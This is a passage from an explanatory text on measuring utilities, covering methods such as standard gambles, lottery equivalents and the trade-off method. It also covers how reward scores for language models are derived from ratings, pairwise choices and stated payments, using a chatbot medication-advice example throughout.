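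The rule also needs a way to decide what counts as one outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shuffled pack of cards, where any particular order has a probability of about one in $8\times10^{67}$, so a person who ignored every improbable outcome would ignore every order. Written answers raise the same problem because almost any particular page of text is extremely improbable. Kosonen discusses grouping outcomes that have equal utility. Beckstead and Thomas avoid the problem with a version of the rule that ranks each gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the tails at both ends whose probability falls below the threshold, except to break ties.

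That version still permits nearly everything it was meant to prevent. With a threshold of 0.00001 and no upper limit on value, a person would give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of some larger one. The threshold also creates the opposite error, because a chance just below it of saving $10^{80}$ lives is treated as no better than a chance just above it of saving one life. An upper limit on value avoids this sudden change, because the largest acceptable sacrifice shrinks in proportion to the probability.

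Small chances also add up. Kosonen imagines people firing guns into the air at a celebration. Each person in the crowd enjoys a moment of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so under this rule the shooting is better for everyone, although a bullet will probably hit someone. The same problem arises for a system that answers millions of requests. If each answer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm in a million answers is about 63%.

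People who ignore small chances can also fall into a trap much like Lin's. Suppose someone ignores chances below one in 10,000 and prefers a one-in-1,000 chance of a great prize to a sure coin. Now suppose they can get either option only if a gate opens, which happens one time in 100. The chance of the prize falls to one in 100,000, which the person ignores, but the chance of the coin is one in 100, which still counts. The person will therefore pay to commit to the coin before the gate opens, and pay again to switch back to the prize if it does. This kind of exploitation comes from violating the independence condition, and Kosonen considers it perhaps the hardest problem for every version of the rule. A person who maximises the expected value of a bounded utility satisfies that condition and does not switch.

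## Eliciting utilities with lotteries

A utility describes how a person would choose among gambles, so the direct way to measure it is to offer them gambles. *Utility Assessment Methods* (Farquhar, 1982) examines about two dozen procedures that decision analysts can use with clients who face risky choices. In most of them, the analyst repeatedly shows the person two options with one outcome or probability left blank, and asks them to fill it in so that they would be equally happy with either option.

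Suppose a chatbot user with a bad cold asks whether they can take paracetamol on top of a cold remedy. The remedy already contains paracetamol, so full doses of both could damage the liver. A rater has four answers to score:

- The dangerous error tells the user to take full doses of both.
- The vague answer suggests asking a pharmacist and adds nothing else.
- The incomplete answer warns against taking both but omits the maximum daily dose.
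- The excellent answer gives the warning, the maximum dose and the signs of an overdose.

### The standard gamble

The rater first picks the worst and best answers. These become the anchors, with utilities of 0 and 1. To score the vague answer, an interviewer then proceeds as follows:

1. The interviewer describes two chatbots. One always sends the vague answer. The other sends the excellent answer with probability $p$ and the dangerous error otherwise.
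2. At $p=0.5$ the rater prefers the first chatbot, and at $p=0.99$ the second.
3. The interviewer narrows the gap until the rater finds the two equally good, at $p=0.9$.

At that point both options have the same expected utility, so

$$u(\text{vague}) = 0.9\cdot 1 + 0.1\cdot 0 = 0.9.$$

The utility of any answer between the anchors is the $p$ at which the rater is indifferent. Suppose the incomplete answer has a utility of 0.98. The three harmless answers then all lie in the top tenth of the scale, because the dangerous error is much worse than any of them.

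The calculation assumes that the rater satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, takes a stated chance of 90% at face value, and can find the point of indifference. Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, considers finding that point cumbersome and proposes a series of simple choices instead. The interviewer fixes $p$, asks whether the rater prefers the sure outcome or the gamble, and repeats the question at other values of $p$. A statistical model that allows for hesitation and inconsistency then estimates the $p$ at which the rater would take the gamble half the time.

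Singpurwalla also requires that the utilities not depend on the anchors. To check this, the interviewer can offer a choice between the incomplete answer for sure and a lottery that gives the excellent answer with probability $q$ and the vague answer otherwise. The rater's earlier answers imply indifference at $q=0.8$, because $0.8\cdot1+0.2\cdot0.9=0.98$. If the rater is instead indifferent at $q=0.6$, the incomplete answer has a utility of 0.96 by this question and 0.98 by the earlier one.

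### Certainty equivalents and lottery equivalents

The certainty-equivalent method fixes the gamble and asks for the sure outcome that matches it. If the gamble gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise, the matching outcome has

$$u(CE)=p\,u(\text{best})+(1-p)\,u(\text{worst})=p.$$

An analyst often starts by asking the rater for an outcome they value as much as an even chance of the two anchors. This outcome has a utility of 0.5. The analyst then asks for an outcome the rater values as much as an even chance of that outcome or the worst, which has a utility of 0.25, and one they value as much as an even chance of that outcome or the best, which has a utility of 0.75.

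The certainty-equivalent method works well for money, where the client can name any sum, but less well when the rater has only a few finished answers to choose from. None of the four chatbot answers is worth 0.5 to the rater. The vague answer is worth more and the dangerous error less, so somebody would have to write an answer in between, perhaps one that needlessly sends the user to hospital. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, note that this method needs a rich supply of outcomes, whereas the standard gamble needs only a rich supply of probabilities.

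Both methods compare a gamble with a certainty, and people tend to favour certainties more than expected utility theory allows. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, therefore compare one lottery with another. In the chatbot example, the first lottery gives the vague answer with probability $q$ and the dangerous error otherwise. The second gives the excellent answer with probability $p$ and the dangerous error otherwise. At indifference,

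$$q\,u(\text{vague}) = p\cdot 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(\text{vague})=\frac{p}{q}.$$

If the interviewer fixes $q$ at 0.5, the rater should be indifferent at $p=0.45$, which again gives 0.9. For the incomplete answer, the matching $p$ is 0.49. When $q=1$, the outcome of the first lottery is certain and the method reduces to the standard gamble.

The rater no longer has to weigh a risk against a sure thing. But the formula still divides one stated probability by another, so it works only if the rater gives both probabilities their stated weight. *Equal Tails* tests a later refinement of the certainty- and lottery-equivalent methods that gives all the gambles in a comparison the same range of outcomes.

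### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe designed the trade-off method so that the probability cancels out. The method requires outcomes that vary in degree, so suppose the rater now judges advice by the hours of discomfort it spares the user. The user may have flu or a cold, and nobody tells the rater how likely each is.

1. Advice A spares the user 2 hours in either case. Advice B spares only 1 hour if it is a cold but more if it is flu. The interviewer asks how many hours B must spare in the case of flu to be as good as A, and the rater says 4.
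2. The interviewer raises A's figure for flu from 2 hours to 4 and leaves both figures for a cold unchanged. The rater says that B must now spare 7 hours in the case of flu.
3. The interviewer raises A's figure for flu to 7, and the rater answers 12.

Let $P$ be the probability that the rater privately gives to flu. The first two answers mean that

$$P\,u(4)+(1-P)\,u(1)=P\,u(2)+(1-P)\,u(2),$$
$$P\,u(7)+(1-P)\,u(1)=P\,u(4)+(1-P)\,u(2).$$

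Rearranging both gives

$$P\,[u(4)-u(2)]=(1-P)\,[u(2)-u(1)]=P\,[u(7)-u(4)].$$

So the step from 2 hours to 4 adds as much utility as the step from 4 to 7. By the same reasoning, the step from 7 to 12 also adds that amount. If 2 hours scores 0 and 12 hours scores 1, then 4 hours scores a third and 7 hours two thirds. The value of $P$ doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. The method also works for a rater who gives flu a weight that differs from its probability, if that weight stays the same across questions. To keep the weight constant under the main theories of such weighting, the analyst chooses reference outcomes, here the 1 and 2 hours for a cold, that do not fall among the outcomes being measured.

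Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined choosing between two operations without knowing which of two diseases they had. Starting from 6 years of life, the average answers among the 41 people kept for the analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Each step adds the same utility, but the steps lengthen from 5.3 years to 8.4, so an extra year adds less utility the longer a person already expects to live.

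Four participants could not complete the sequence because no length of life was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. Wakker and Deneffe attribute this to the limits of a human lifespan and to the size of the steps they chose. A person whose utility has an upper limit must eventually reach such a point, since only a finite number of equal steps fit below that limit. But a person whose utility has no upper limit will also reach one if the available outcomes run out.

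The method also lets the analyst test the theory behind it. Suppose the step from 2 hours to 4 matches the step from 4 to 7 in one set of questions, and the step from 4 to 8 in another. Since 8 hours is better than 7, no expected-utility scale can fit both answers. Wakker (2013) proves in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method* that if such contradictions never occur and a few ordinary conditions hold, the person maximises expected utility. His theorem covers sums of money between a fixed minimum and maximum, and the resulting utility function is continuous. A continuous function over such a range always has a highest and a lowest value, so the utility is bounded whatever the person's attitude to risk.

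### Outcomes beyond the anchors

Like any fixed collection, the four chatbot answers include a best and a worst. Their scores lie between 0 and 1 only because the interviewer scored the best answer 1 and the worst 0.

Now suppose someone writes a fifth answer, which notices that the user's other symptoms suggest meningitis and tells them to call an ambulance. The rater prefers it to the excellent answer. Farquhar gives the question to ask in such cases. The rater compares the old best outcome for sure with a gamble that gives the new outcome with probability $p$ and the old worst otherwise. At indifference,

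$$1=p\,u(\text{new})+(1-p)\cdot 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(\text{new})=\frac1p.$$

A rater who would trade the excellent answer for a 20% chance of the life-saving one, but not for a smaller chance, gives the life-saving answer a utility of 5.

A similar question works below the old minimum. Suppose a sixth answer recommends a lethal dose. The rater compares the dangerous error for sure with a gamble that gives the excellent answer with probability $p$ and the lethal one otherwise. At indifference,

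$$0=p\cdot 1+(1-p)\,u(\text{lethal}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(\text{lethal})=-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the rater demands a 95% chance of the excellent answer before risking the lethal one, the lethal answer has a utility of −19. Neither formula bounds the utilities it produces.

| Utility of a new best outcome | Chance of it that matches the old best | Utility of a new worst outcome | Chance of it that matches the old worst |
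|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | −1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | −9 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −999,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With the two new answers, the chatbot scale runs from −19 to 5. If the developers rescale it to run from 0 to 1 again, the original four answers take up about 4% of the scale, from 0.79 for the dangerous error to 0.83 for the excellent answer.

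### States worse than death

Health economists often need the formula for outcomes below the minimum. They give full health a value of 1 and death a value of 0, so that they can multiply years of life by the quality of those years. But some people consider some states of severe illness worse than death. In a standard gamble, such a person chooses between immediate death and a treatment that restores full health with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves them in the severe state. If they are indifferent between the two, the state's value is $-p/(1-p)$, which falls without bound as $p$ approaches 1.

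A single such value can dominate an average. Suppose 99 people value a state at 0.5 and one person, who would accept the treatment only with a 99% chance of success, values it at −99. The average is about −0.5, which makes the state worse than death, although 99 of the 100 people valued it as better than death.

A common convention replaces $-p/(1-p)$ with $-p$, which can never fall below −1. In the example, the extreme value becomes −0.99 and the average rises to about 0.49. The convention keeps each person's ranking of the states but changes how gambles rank by expected value. The respondent who needed a 99% chance of success would refuse the treatment at 90%. But with a value of −0.99 for the severe state, the treatment has an expected value of 0.80 at those odds, above the 0 for death.

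Another common method, the time trade-off, uses years of life instead of probabilities. A respondent might compare 10 years of full health followed by 10 years in a severe state with a shorter life in full health. If 7 years of full health is just as good, then $7=10+10u$, and $u=-0.3$. The respondent can give up at most 10 healthy years, so this question cannot produce a value below −1, however terrible the state is. This floor depends on the lengths of time in the question, so with 20 healthy years before the same 10 years of illness, it would be −2. Researchers in Slovenia who interviewed about 200 adults with questions of this general type put the worst state on a children's health questionnaire at −0.691.

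### Testing for a ceiling

Because $u=1/p$, an upper limit on a rater's utility implies a lower limit on the chances the rater will accept. If no possible answer has a utility above $M$, the rater will not give up the excellent answer for a chance below $1/M$ of any prize.

The reasoning also works in reverse. If the rater would refuse a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however good, then no prize has a utility above one million, because the rater would accept that chance of a prize with a higher utility. Utility is therefore bounded above only if there is some probability below which the rater would refuse a chance of any prize. It is bounded below only if there is some probability of disaster small enough that the rater would accept it to replace the dangerous error with the excellent answer, however bad the disaster.

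No finite set of questions can establish that such a probability exists, because a rater who refuses a one-in-a-million chance at each of 1,000 prizes might still accept the same chance at a prize that nobody described. If the rater does accept a one-in-a-million chance at some prize, any ceiling on their utility must be at least a million, but there could still be a ceiling just above that.

An interviewer could ask the rater directly whether any prize would be tempting at those odds, much as Cramer asked himself how much wealth would be enough. But the rater would be predicting choices they have never faced, and the interviewer could check the answer only one prize at a time.

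In practice the analyst often decides whether utility has a ceiling by choosing a type of curve. In Farquhar's account of the process, the analyst looks for general properties, boundedness among them, before asking most of the questions, and then picks a family of curves with those properties. Two of the families he lists are exponential curves, which level off, and logarithmic curves, which never do. Over a limited range the two can be almost identical. If $x$ is the number of hours of discomfort spared, compare

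$$u_1(x)=\frac{1-e^{-x/10}}{1-e^{-1}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2(x)=\frac{\ln(1+0.17x)}{\ln 2.7}.$$

Both $u_1$ and $u_2$ give 0 for no hours and 1 for 10 hours, and they differ by less than 0.01 between those points. Few raters could give answers precise enough to tell them apart. Yet $u_1$ never exceeds about 1.58, while $u_2$ reaches 2 at 37 hours and rises without limit.

### Chaining and accumulated error

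Measuring the utility of an extremely good outcome with a single question requires an extremely small probability, which people find hard to judge. If a rater treats a chance of one in 1,000 as though it were one in 500, a prize with a true utility of 500 is assigned 1,000. Analysts can avoid such small probabilities by chaining, which uses earlier answers to calculate later utilities.

Farquhar describes one chain of questions that uses only even odds. The interviewer asks for an outcome so good that an even chance of it or the worst outcome is exactly as good as getting the current best outcome for sure. Its utility must be 2. The interviewer then repeats the question with this new outcome as the current best, which gives an outcome with a utility of 4, and continues. After ten answers the utility is 1,024. A St. Petersburg game needs prizes whose utilities keep doubling in this way, so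 a rater who could name such outcomes forever would be vulnerable to that game. A rater who gets stuck may have reached a ceiling on utility, or may be unable to think of anything better.

Errors in a chain multiply. Suppose the rater is slightly too easily satisfied, so each new outcome is recorded as worth twice the last one but is really worth only 1.8 times as much. After ten answers the true utility is $1.8^{10}$, or about 357, while the recorded utility is 1,024. An error of about 11% at each step has grown to almost 190%. Random errors partly cancel out, but a steady bias does not. McCord and de Neufville list this compounding of errors among the main drawbacks of the conventional methods, along with the way the range of outcomes changes from one question to the next.

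Another form of chaining compares each outcome with its nearest neighbours above and below. Farquhar reports that the statisticians Melvin Novick and Dennis Lindley think imprecise answers have little effect on the resulting utilities as long as no probability is close to 0 or 1. They also recommend asking more questions than the calculation requires. If the answers conflict, they choose the utilities that best fit all of them.

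### A survey of life satisfaction

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) used chained standard gambles with 300 people chosen to match the UK population by age, sex and political affiliation, and analysed 297 responses. The outcomes were death and five imaginary lives, described by career, relationships and physical fitness. Life A was almost ideal, and in life E a person was lonely, poor and too ill to work. Participants also rated each life on the usual 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale, and the median ratings for lives A to E were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

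Each participant made twelve choices. Four were medical decisions about the participant's own life, each between one state for sure and a gamble on the next better or next worse state. Another four used the same states but asked the participant to choose as a policymaker between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that improved most lives and worsened the rest. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. The last four were personal decisions again, but with states further apart, to check the utilities from the first four.

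The survey first offered a gamble with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. If the participant refused, it lowered the chance to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million. It never asked for an exact point of indifference. It illustrated the odds with pictures and comparisons, such as the 1 in 100 chance that a UK adult aged 20 to 49 will die within ten years.

Cooper and colleagues placed the point of indifference midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the highest chance that the participant accepted and the lowest that the participant refused. If $q$ is that chance of the worse outcome, then

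$$\lambda=\frac{u(\text{sure})-u(\text{worse})}{u(\text{better})-u(\text{sure})}=\frac{1-q}{q}$$

measures how large the possible loss is compared with the possible gain. Someone who refuses a 1 in 2 chance and accepts 1 in 5 has $q\approx0.32$ and $\lambda\approx2.2$, so the step down from the sure state is worth 2.2 times the step up.

The median $\lambda$ was 2.2 in each of the four personal gambles. In the policy gambles, it was 30.6 when death was the worse outcome and 6.1 in each of the others. The table shows the utilities of a hypothetical participant who gave the median answer every time, scaled so that death is 0 and life A is 1.

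| Life | Median rating | Utility from personal gambles | Utility from policy gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 0.97 | 0.9999 |
| C | 6 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| D | 4 | 0.80 | 0.994 |
| E | 2 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Death | – | 0 | 0 |

In the policy gambles, avoiding death takes up nearly the whole scale, as the dangerous error did in the chatbot example. Some participants refused even a one-in-a-million chance of death for some people in exchange for better lives for the rest. Cooper and colleagues treated these participants' aversion to death as infinite, which made all five lives equally good on a scale that starts at death. To recover any differences among the lives, they had to leave out the gambles with death. A participant who would have accepted a one-in-ten-million chance would have given the same answers, so the survey could not distinguish a very low threshold from a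 refusal to accept any risk of death.

Chaining also makes the wide gaps between the odds matter more. A participant who always refuses 1 in 2 and accepts 1 in 5 could have a true $\lambda$ anywhere from 1 to 4. The utility of life E is 0.20 if $\lambda$ is 1 at every step and 0.75 if it is 4 at every step, so the table's figure of 0.55 is one of many values that fit the same four answers.

As a check, Cooper and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of choice to all eight personal gambles. The resulting utilities were similar but varied less between people. The model fitted well for 53% of participants.

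With death excluded, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk, 87% were averse to inequality in society, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk. The two aversions had a correlation of 0.62, and neither was clearly related to political views.

Cooper and colleagues then applied the utilities to the actual distribution of life satisfaction in the UK, which averages 7.45. They calculated that this distribution is as good as everyone having a life satisfaction of 6.99, using the mean of the personal utilities, or 5.69, using the median of the policy ones. To combine people's utilities, they rescaled each person's curve so that it varied equally over the UK distribution, a convention that gives everyone an equal say. If participants overweighted small chances as much as an earlier experiment suggests, the equivalent levels are 0.30 to 0.74 points below the average, rather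 than 0.46 to 1.76.

The choices were hypothetical, and about one in six participants did not complete all the policy and personal gambles. Some of these participants said they were uncomfortable with decisions about death or with deciding for others. Because participants were more cautious when deciding for other people, Cooper and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing so should be too. They also recommend that no system that needs these utilities should run without human supervision.

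The survey included no state worse than death, although an earlier study by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues found that people rated death at about 2 out of 10, the same as life E. The survey also included no life better than life A. Every utility therefore fell between 0 and 1, and no answer could show how small a chance of a life better than A a participant would accept.

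## Scores from ratings, stated payments and pairwise choices

Developers rarely ask raters to choose between gambles. They usually ask them to rate an answer, choose between two answers, or say how much better one answer is, because raters can respond quickly. A few researchers have asked how much money the better answer would be worth. None of these questions involves risk, so treating the resulting numbers as utilities requires further assumptions.

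### Ratings

On a five-point form, the excellent paracetamol answer and the answer that recognises meningitis would both get the top score of 5, although the standard gamble gave them utilities of 1 and 5. A system rewarded directly with these ratings would get no extra reward for the life-saving answer.

Below the ceiling, the distances between labels have no clear meaning. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) examined what was then the usual way to compare text-writing systems, which was to rate samples of their output and average the ratings. They treat each system as a lottery over texts, so its average rating estimates its expected utility if each rating is a utility. But the labels from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they give only an order, and the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. Averaging requires cardinal scores, whose differences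 are meaningful. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call confusing the two ordinal-cardinal conflation, and they cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so.

Average ratings can put two systems in the wrong order even if the steps between ratings are equal. Suppose a rater's utilities run from 0 to 5 and the rater rounds each one up to a whole number. System X's answers always have a utility of 3.0, so they get a 3. System Y's answers have a utility of 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half, so they get a 3 or a 4. X has the higher expected utility, 3.0 against 2.6, but Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3. With equal steps, this reversal can happen only when the systems' expected utilities are less than one step apart, as they often are when a new system improves only slightly on an old one.

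A scale from 0 to 100 reduces the rounding, but raters may still use different parts of it. If one rater scores everything between 0 and 10 and another scores everything between 90 and 100, a system scores higher if the second rater happens to rate more of its answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier that averaging across raters works if they all agree on the best and worst outcomes and give those outcomes the same two scores. Researchers can come close to this in translation tasks by showing every rater a correct and an incorrect translation, but stories and open conversation have no agreed best answer to show.

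Their alternative was to have raters read samples from two systems and state the probability that they prefer one to the other. They tested it on stories written by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes, for which earlier research led them to expect five results. The new method recovered all five, while five-point ratings recovered two and scored human stories significantly lower than the largest model's. However, the method scores whole systems, so it doesn't supply a reward for individual answers.

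Raters who agree completely on which answers are better may still differ in how strict they are. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, model a rater as giving a thumbs-up to every item above a private threshold, so a rater separates two items only if the threshold falls between them. The expected number of raters needed for a complete ranking is infinite, although some finite number is always enough. Two items occasionally lie so close together that separating them takes a vast number of raters, and these rare cases dominate the average, as in the St. Petersburg game.

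Villemaud and colleagues show that a nearly perfect ranking of $n$ items needs on the order of $n^2$ raters, or about a million for 1,000 items. Sorting the same items by pairwise comparison takes on the order of $n\log n$ questions, or roughly 10,000. This strongly favors comparisons for ranking answers, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart the answers are.

### Sliders and graded comparisons

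A slider lets raters compare two options and also report how strongly they prefer one. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had a robot propose two ways of serving a drink. The user moved a slider to 1 for a strong preference for the first, to −1 for a strong preference for the second, or to a point in between. Let $\delta$ be the largest reward difference between any two paths the robot could take, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of $\delta$ at which a user pushes the slider all the way. For smaller differences, a user who makes no errors answers

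$$\psi=\frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta},$$

where $r(P)$ and $r(Q)$ are the rewards of the two paths. If $\delta$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.7, a difference of 3.5 puts the slider at 0.5, while differences of 7, 8 and 10 all put it at 1. An answer of 1 therefore tells the robot only that the difference is at least 7.

Wilde and colleagues prove that, when answers contain no errors, a robot's worst-case error is never larger with slider answers than with plain choices. Two user studies with a real robot also suggested that it learns more effectively from a slider. But each user has a private scale, so two people who both answer 1 may mean differences of very different sizes. The largest difference also depends on which paths the robot can take.

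Language-model developers more often use labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of adding these labels to Bradley-Terry training. For its language model Llama 2, Meta tried subtracting a margin of up to 3 from the score difference, so that a strong preference required a wider gap. Another group gave strong preferences up to three times the weight. Neither of these two methods limits the scores, because a wider gap always fits the data a little better.

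The third method does limit the score gap for each pair. It turns each label into a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest, and trains the model to predict that probability. The best fit for a 0.95 label is a gap of 2.9, and a wider gap fits worse.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these margins, weights and probabilities by intuition. Their method learns a series of thresholds from the data, so that a score difference between two neighbouring thresholds corresponds to one label. The top label covers every difference above the last threshold, however large, much like the end of the slider. They also prove that if some set of scores and thresholds sorts every training example correctly, the fitted values grow without limit unless the developers add a penalty for large values. This is because scaling up all the scores and thresholds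 together keeps every example in its category and makes the predictions more confident. On new comparisons, their models predicted the rater's label or a neighbouring one about 85% of the time, which is a lenient test.

### Why Bradley-Terry scores have no ceiling

Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the score difference that a win rate implies. Social scientists use the same formula to place texts on scales such as the negativity of an advertisement, as in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025). If answer $i$ beats answer $j$ in a share $p$ of comparisons, then

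$$r_i-r_j=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Share of comparisons won | Score difference |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 |
| 1 | no finite value |

Each tenfold fall in the share of losses adds about 2.3 points, and an answer that never loses has no finite score.

Unbeaten answers are common in practice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that preference datasets typically compare each pair only once, so the winner of each pair has won every time. A reward model scores all answers with the same network, and conflicting judgements about similar answers keep many score gaps from growing, but the formula doesn't determine where the gaps stop growing.

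The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large scores. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) prove for a broad family of comparison models that a Gaussian prior, which treats scores far from zero as unlikely, always gives one finite best estimate. But the prior doesn't impose a fixed ceiling. Suppose the scores of two answers have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. If one answer wins their only comparison, the estimated difference between their scores is 0.7. The difference is 2.1 after 10 straight wins, 3.9 after 100 and 5.8 after 1,000, and it keeps rising with more wins. A prior with a larger variance would give larger differences for the same choices.

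Scores can also grow large without any unbeaten answer, because differences add up. If eleven answers are ranked and each beats the one below it in 90% of comparisons, the top answer scores about 22 points more than the bottom one. That gap implies that the top answer would lose to the bottom one about once in 3.5 billion comparisons. No rater has expressed that much confidence, and no dataset could test it. Training on probability labels limits the gap for each labeled pair, but it doesn't prevent those gaps from adding up.

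### Obvious differences and large ones

The unit of a Bradley-Terry score comes from the randomness in raters' choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a more general one by setting the scale of this noise to 1. If raters were more careful and the noise halved, they would choose the better answer more consistently and all the fitted score differences would double, even though the raters valued the answers the same as before.

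Whitfill and Slocum give an example of why consistent choices are a poor measure of importance. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. In the paracetamol case, suppose the excellent answer beats a misspelled copy of itself in 99.9% of comparisons and beats the dangerous error equally often. Both score differences are 6.9. On the utility scale, however, the dangerous error is one unit below the excellent answer, while the misspelled copy might be only a thousandth of a unit below it. The rater would then accept at most a 0.1% risk of the dangerous error to correct the spelling.

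A dangerous mistake can also produce a small score difference. If an answer gives a wrong maximum dose and few raters notice, the correct answer might win only 60% of comparisons, for a score difference of 0.4. The wrong dose would then count for about a seventeenth as much as a misspelling.

Choice rates can still give some information about how much better one answer is than another. If raters find all differences equally easy to notice and make the same amount of random error on every pair, they will choose the better answer more often as its advantage grows. These assumptions might hold for many pairs of similar answers to one request, but they are much less plausible across requests that range from chemistry to poetry.

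### A theorem about choices

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons between answers cannot always identify the best model, however many comparisons there are. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two requests, with each model giving the better answer to one of them. Two developers can agree on which answer is better in each case but disagree about which request matters more, so that one prefers the first model overall and the other prefers the second. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data must recommend the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

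In their illustration, model A avoids a dangerous medical error, a benefit worth 100, and model B answers two other requests slightly better, a benefit worth 0.2 each time. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is much better overall.

Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. By the end, the average fit had improved, but the fit for 27% of the comparisons had worsened.

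The theorem applies to error-free choices between two finished answers to the same request, so it does not show that choices in general contain too little information. In a standard gamble, the rater also only makes choices, but these reveal utilities because some of the options are lotteries. Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring scores from choices among lotteries as future work.

They also work out how much the scores can still vary once the best model is fixed for every possible set of candidates. Developers can multiply all scores by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each request without changing how any two models compare. A ceiling on the score therefore has no definite meaning until the developers choose a zero for every request. A ceiling of 10 might leave plenty of room above an ordinary answer to one request and none above an ordinary answer to another.

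### Willingness to pay

To measure how much each improvement matters, Whitfill and Slocum ask raters for their willingness to pay, the largest sum they would give up to get the better answer instead of the worse one. For request $x_i$, let $w_i$ be the stated payment for moving from answer $y_i$ to answer $y_i'$. They then choose the score $r$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\bigl(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\bigr)^2.$$

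A stated payment of 5 moves the score difference towards 5 but not past it, so finite payments give finite score differences even if raters always prefer the same answer. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data to cover every request and every pair of answers, the developer most prefers the model with the highest average score. The proof assumes that the developer's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the payments reflect those preferences, and that utility rises in proportion to money.

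Five hired raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from two public datasets. They estimated that stating a payment added about 6 to 10% to the time per item. A pair of responses to a question about data structures, the worse of which was just an error code, received a value of 6.34, while a pair of adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family" received 0.13.

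Only one rater judged each item in the training data, so we cannot tell from these data whether a second rater would have named a similar sum. On a small separate set, agreement between raters was about 67%. Raters sometimes scored improvements in money and sometimes relative to a reference improvement worth 1. To make the raters comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's values by the standard deviation of those values, a measure of their spread. This treats all raters as having equally varied preferences, much as Cooper and colleagues did with life satisfaction.

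The adjusted values have a single peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but the inference is doubtful because that model assumes logistic noise when a rater compares a particular pair and makes no assumption about how the true differences are distributed across pairs. The thin tails suggest that enormous payments were rare for these conversations, but they don't show what a rater would pay for an answer that saves a life.

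### Testing the payment scores

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on choices with DPO and another on payments with a modified version of DPO. On new items, the payment-trained model predicted payments with 55.92% lower squared error, so the payments contain a learnable pattern that the choices alone do not supply. However, the payment-trained model was tested on the same kind of label it was trained on. If raters consistently named sums that had little to do with how much they valued the answers, a model trained on those sums would still predict them better than one trained on choices.

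A more independent test compared the scores with raters' preferences between whole models. Each pair of models differed on only three requests, so a rater could judge them directly. The payment method matched the rater's preference in 90.3% of 401 cases, and the choice method in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods gave different results, they matched it 91.7% and 33.3% of the time. These figures can add up to more than 100% because a tie counts as correct for both. This is the best evidence that the payments help to weigh one request against another. But the gap may be overstated, because Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising.

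In a simulation, the modified method received exact score differences from an existing reward model, while ordinary DPO received only the direction of each preference. The modified method reached a 50% higher average score, and it scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows how useful accurate differences could be, but the payments that human raters state are much noisier.

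They also trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the real payments, with smaller gains:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
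| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

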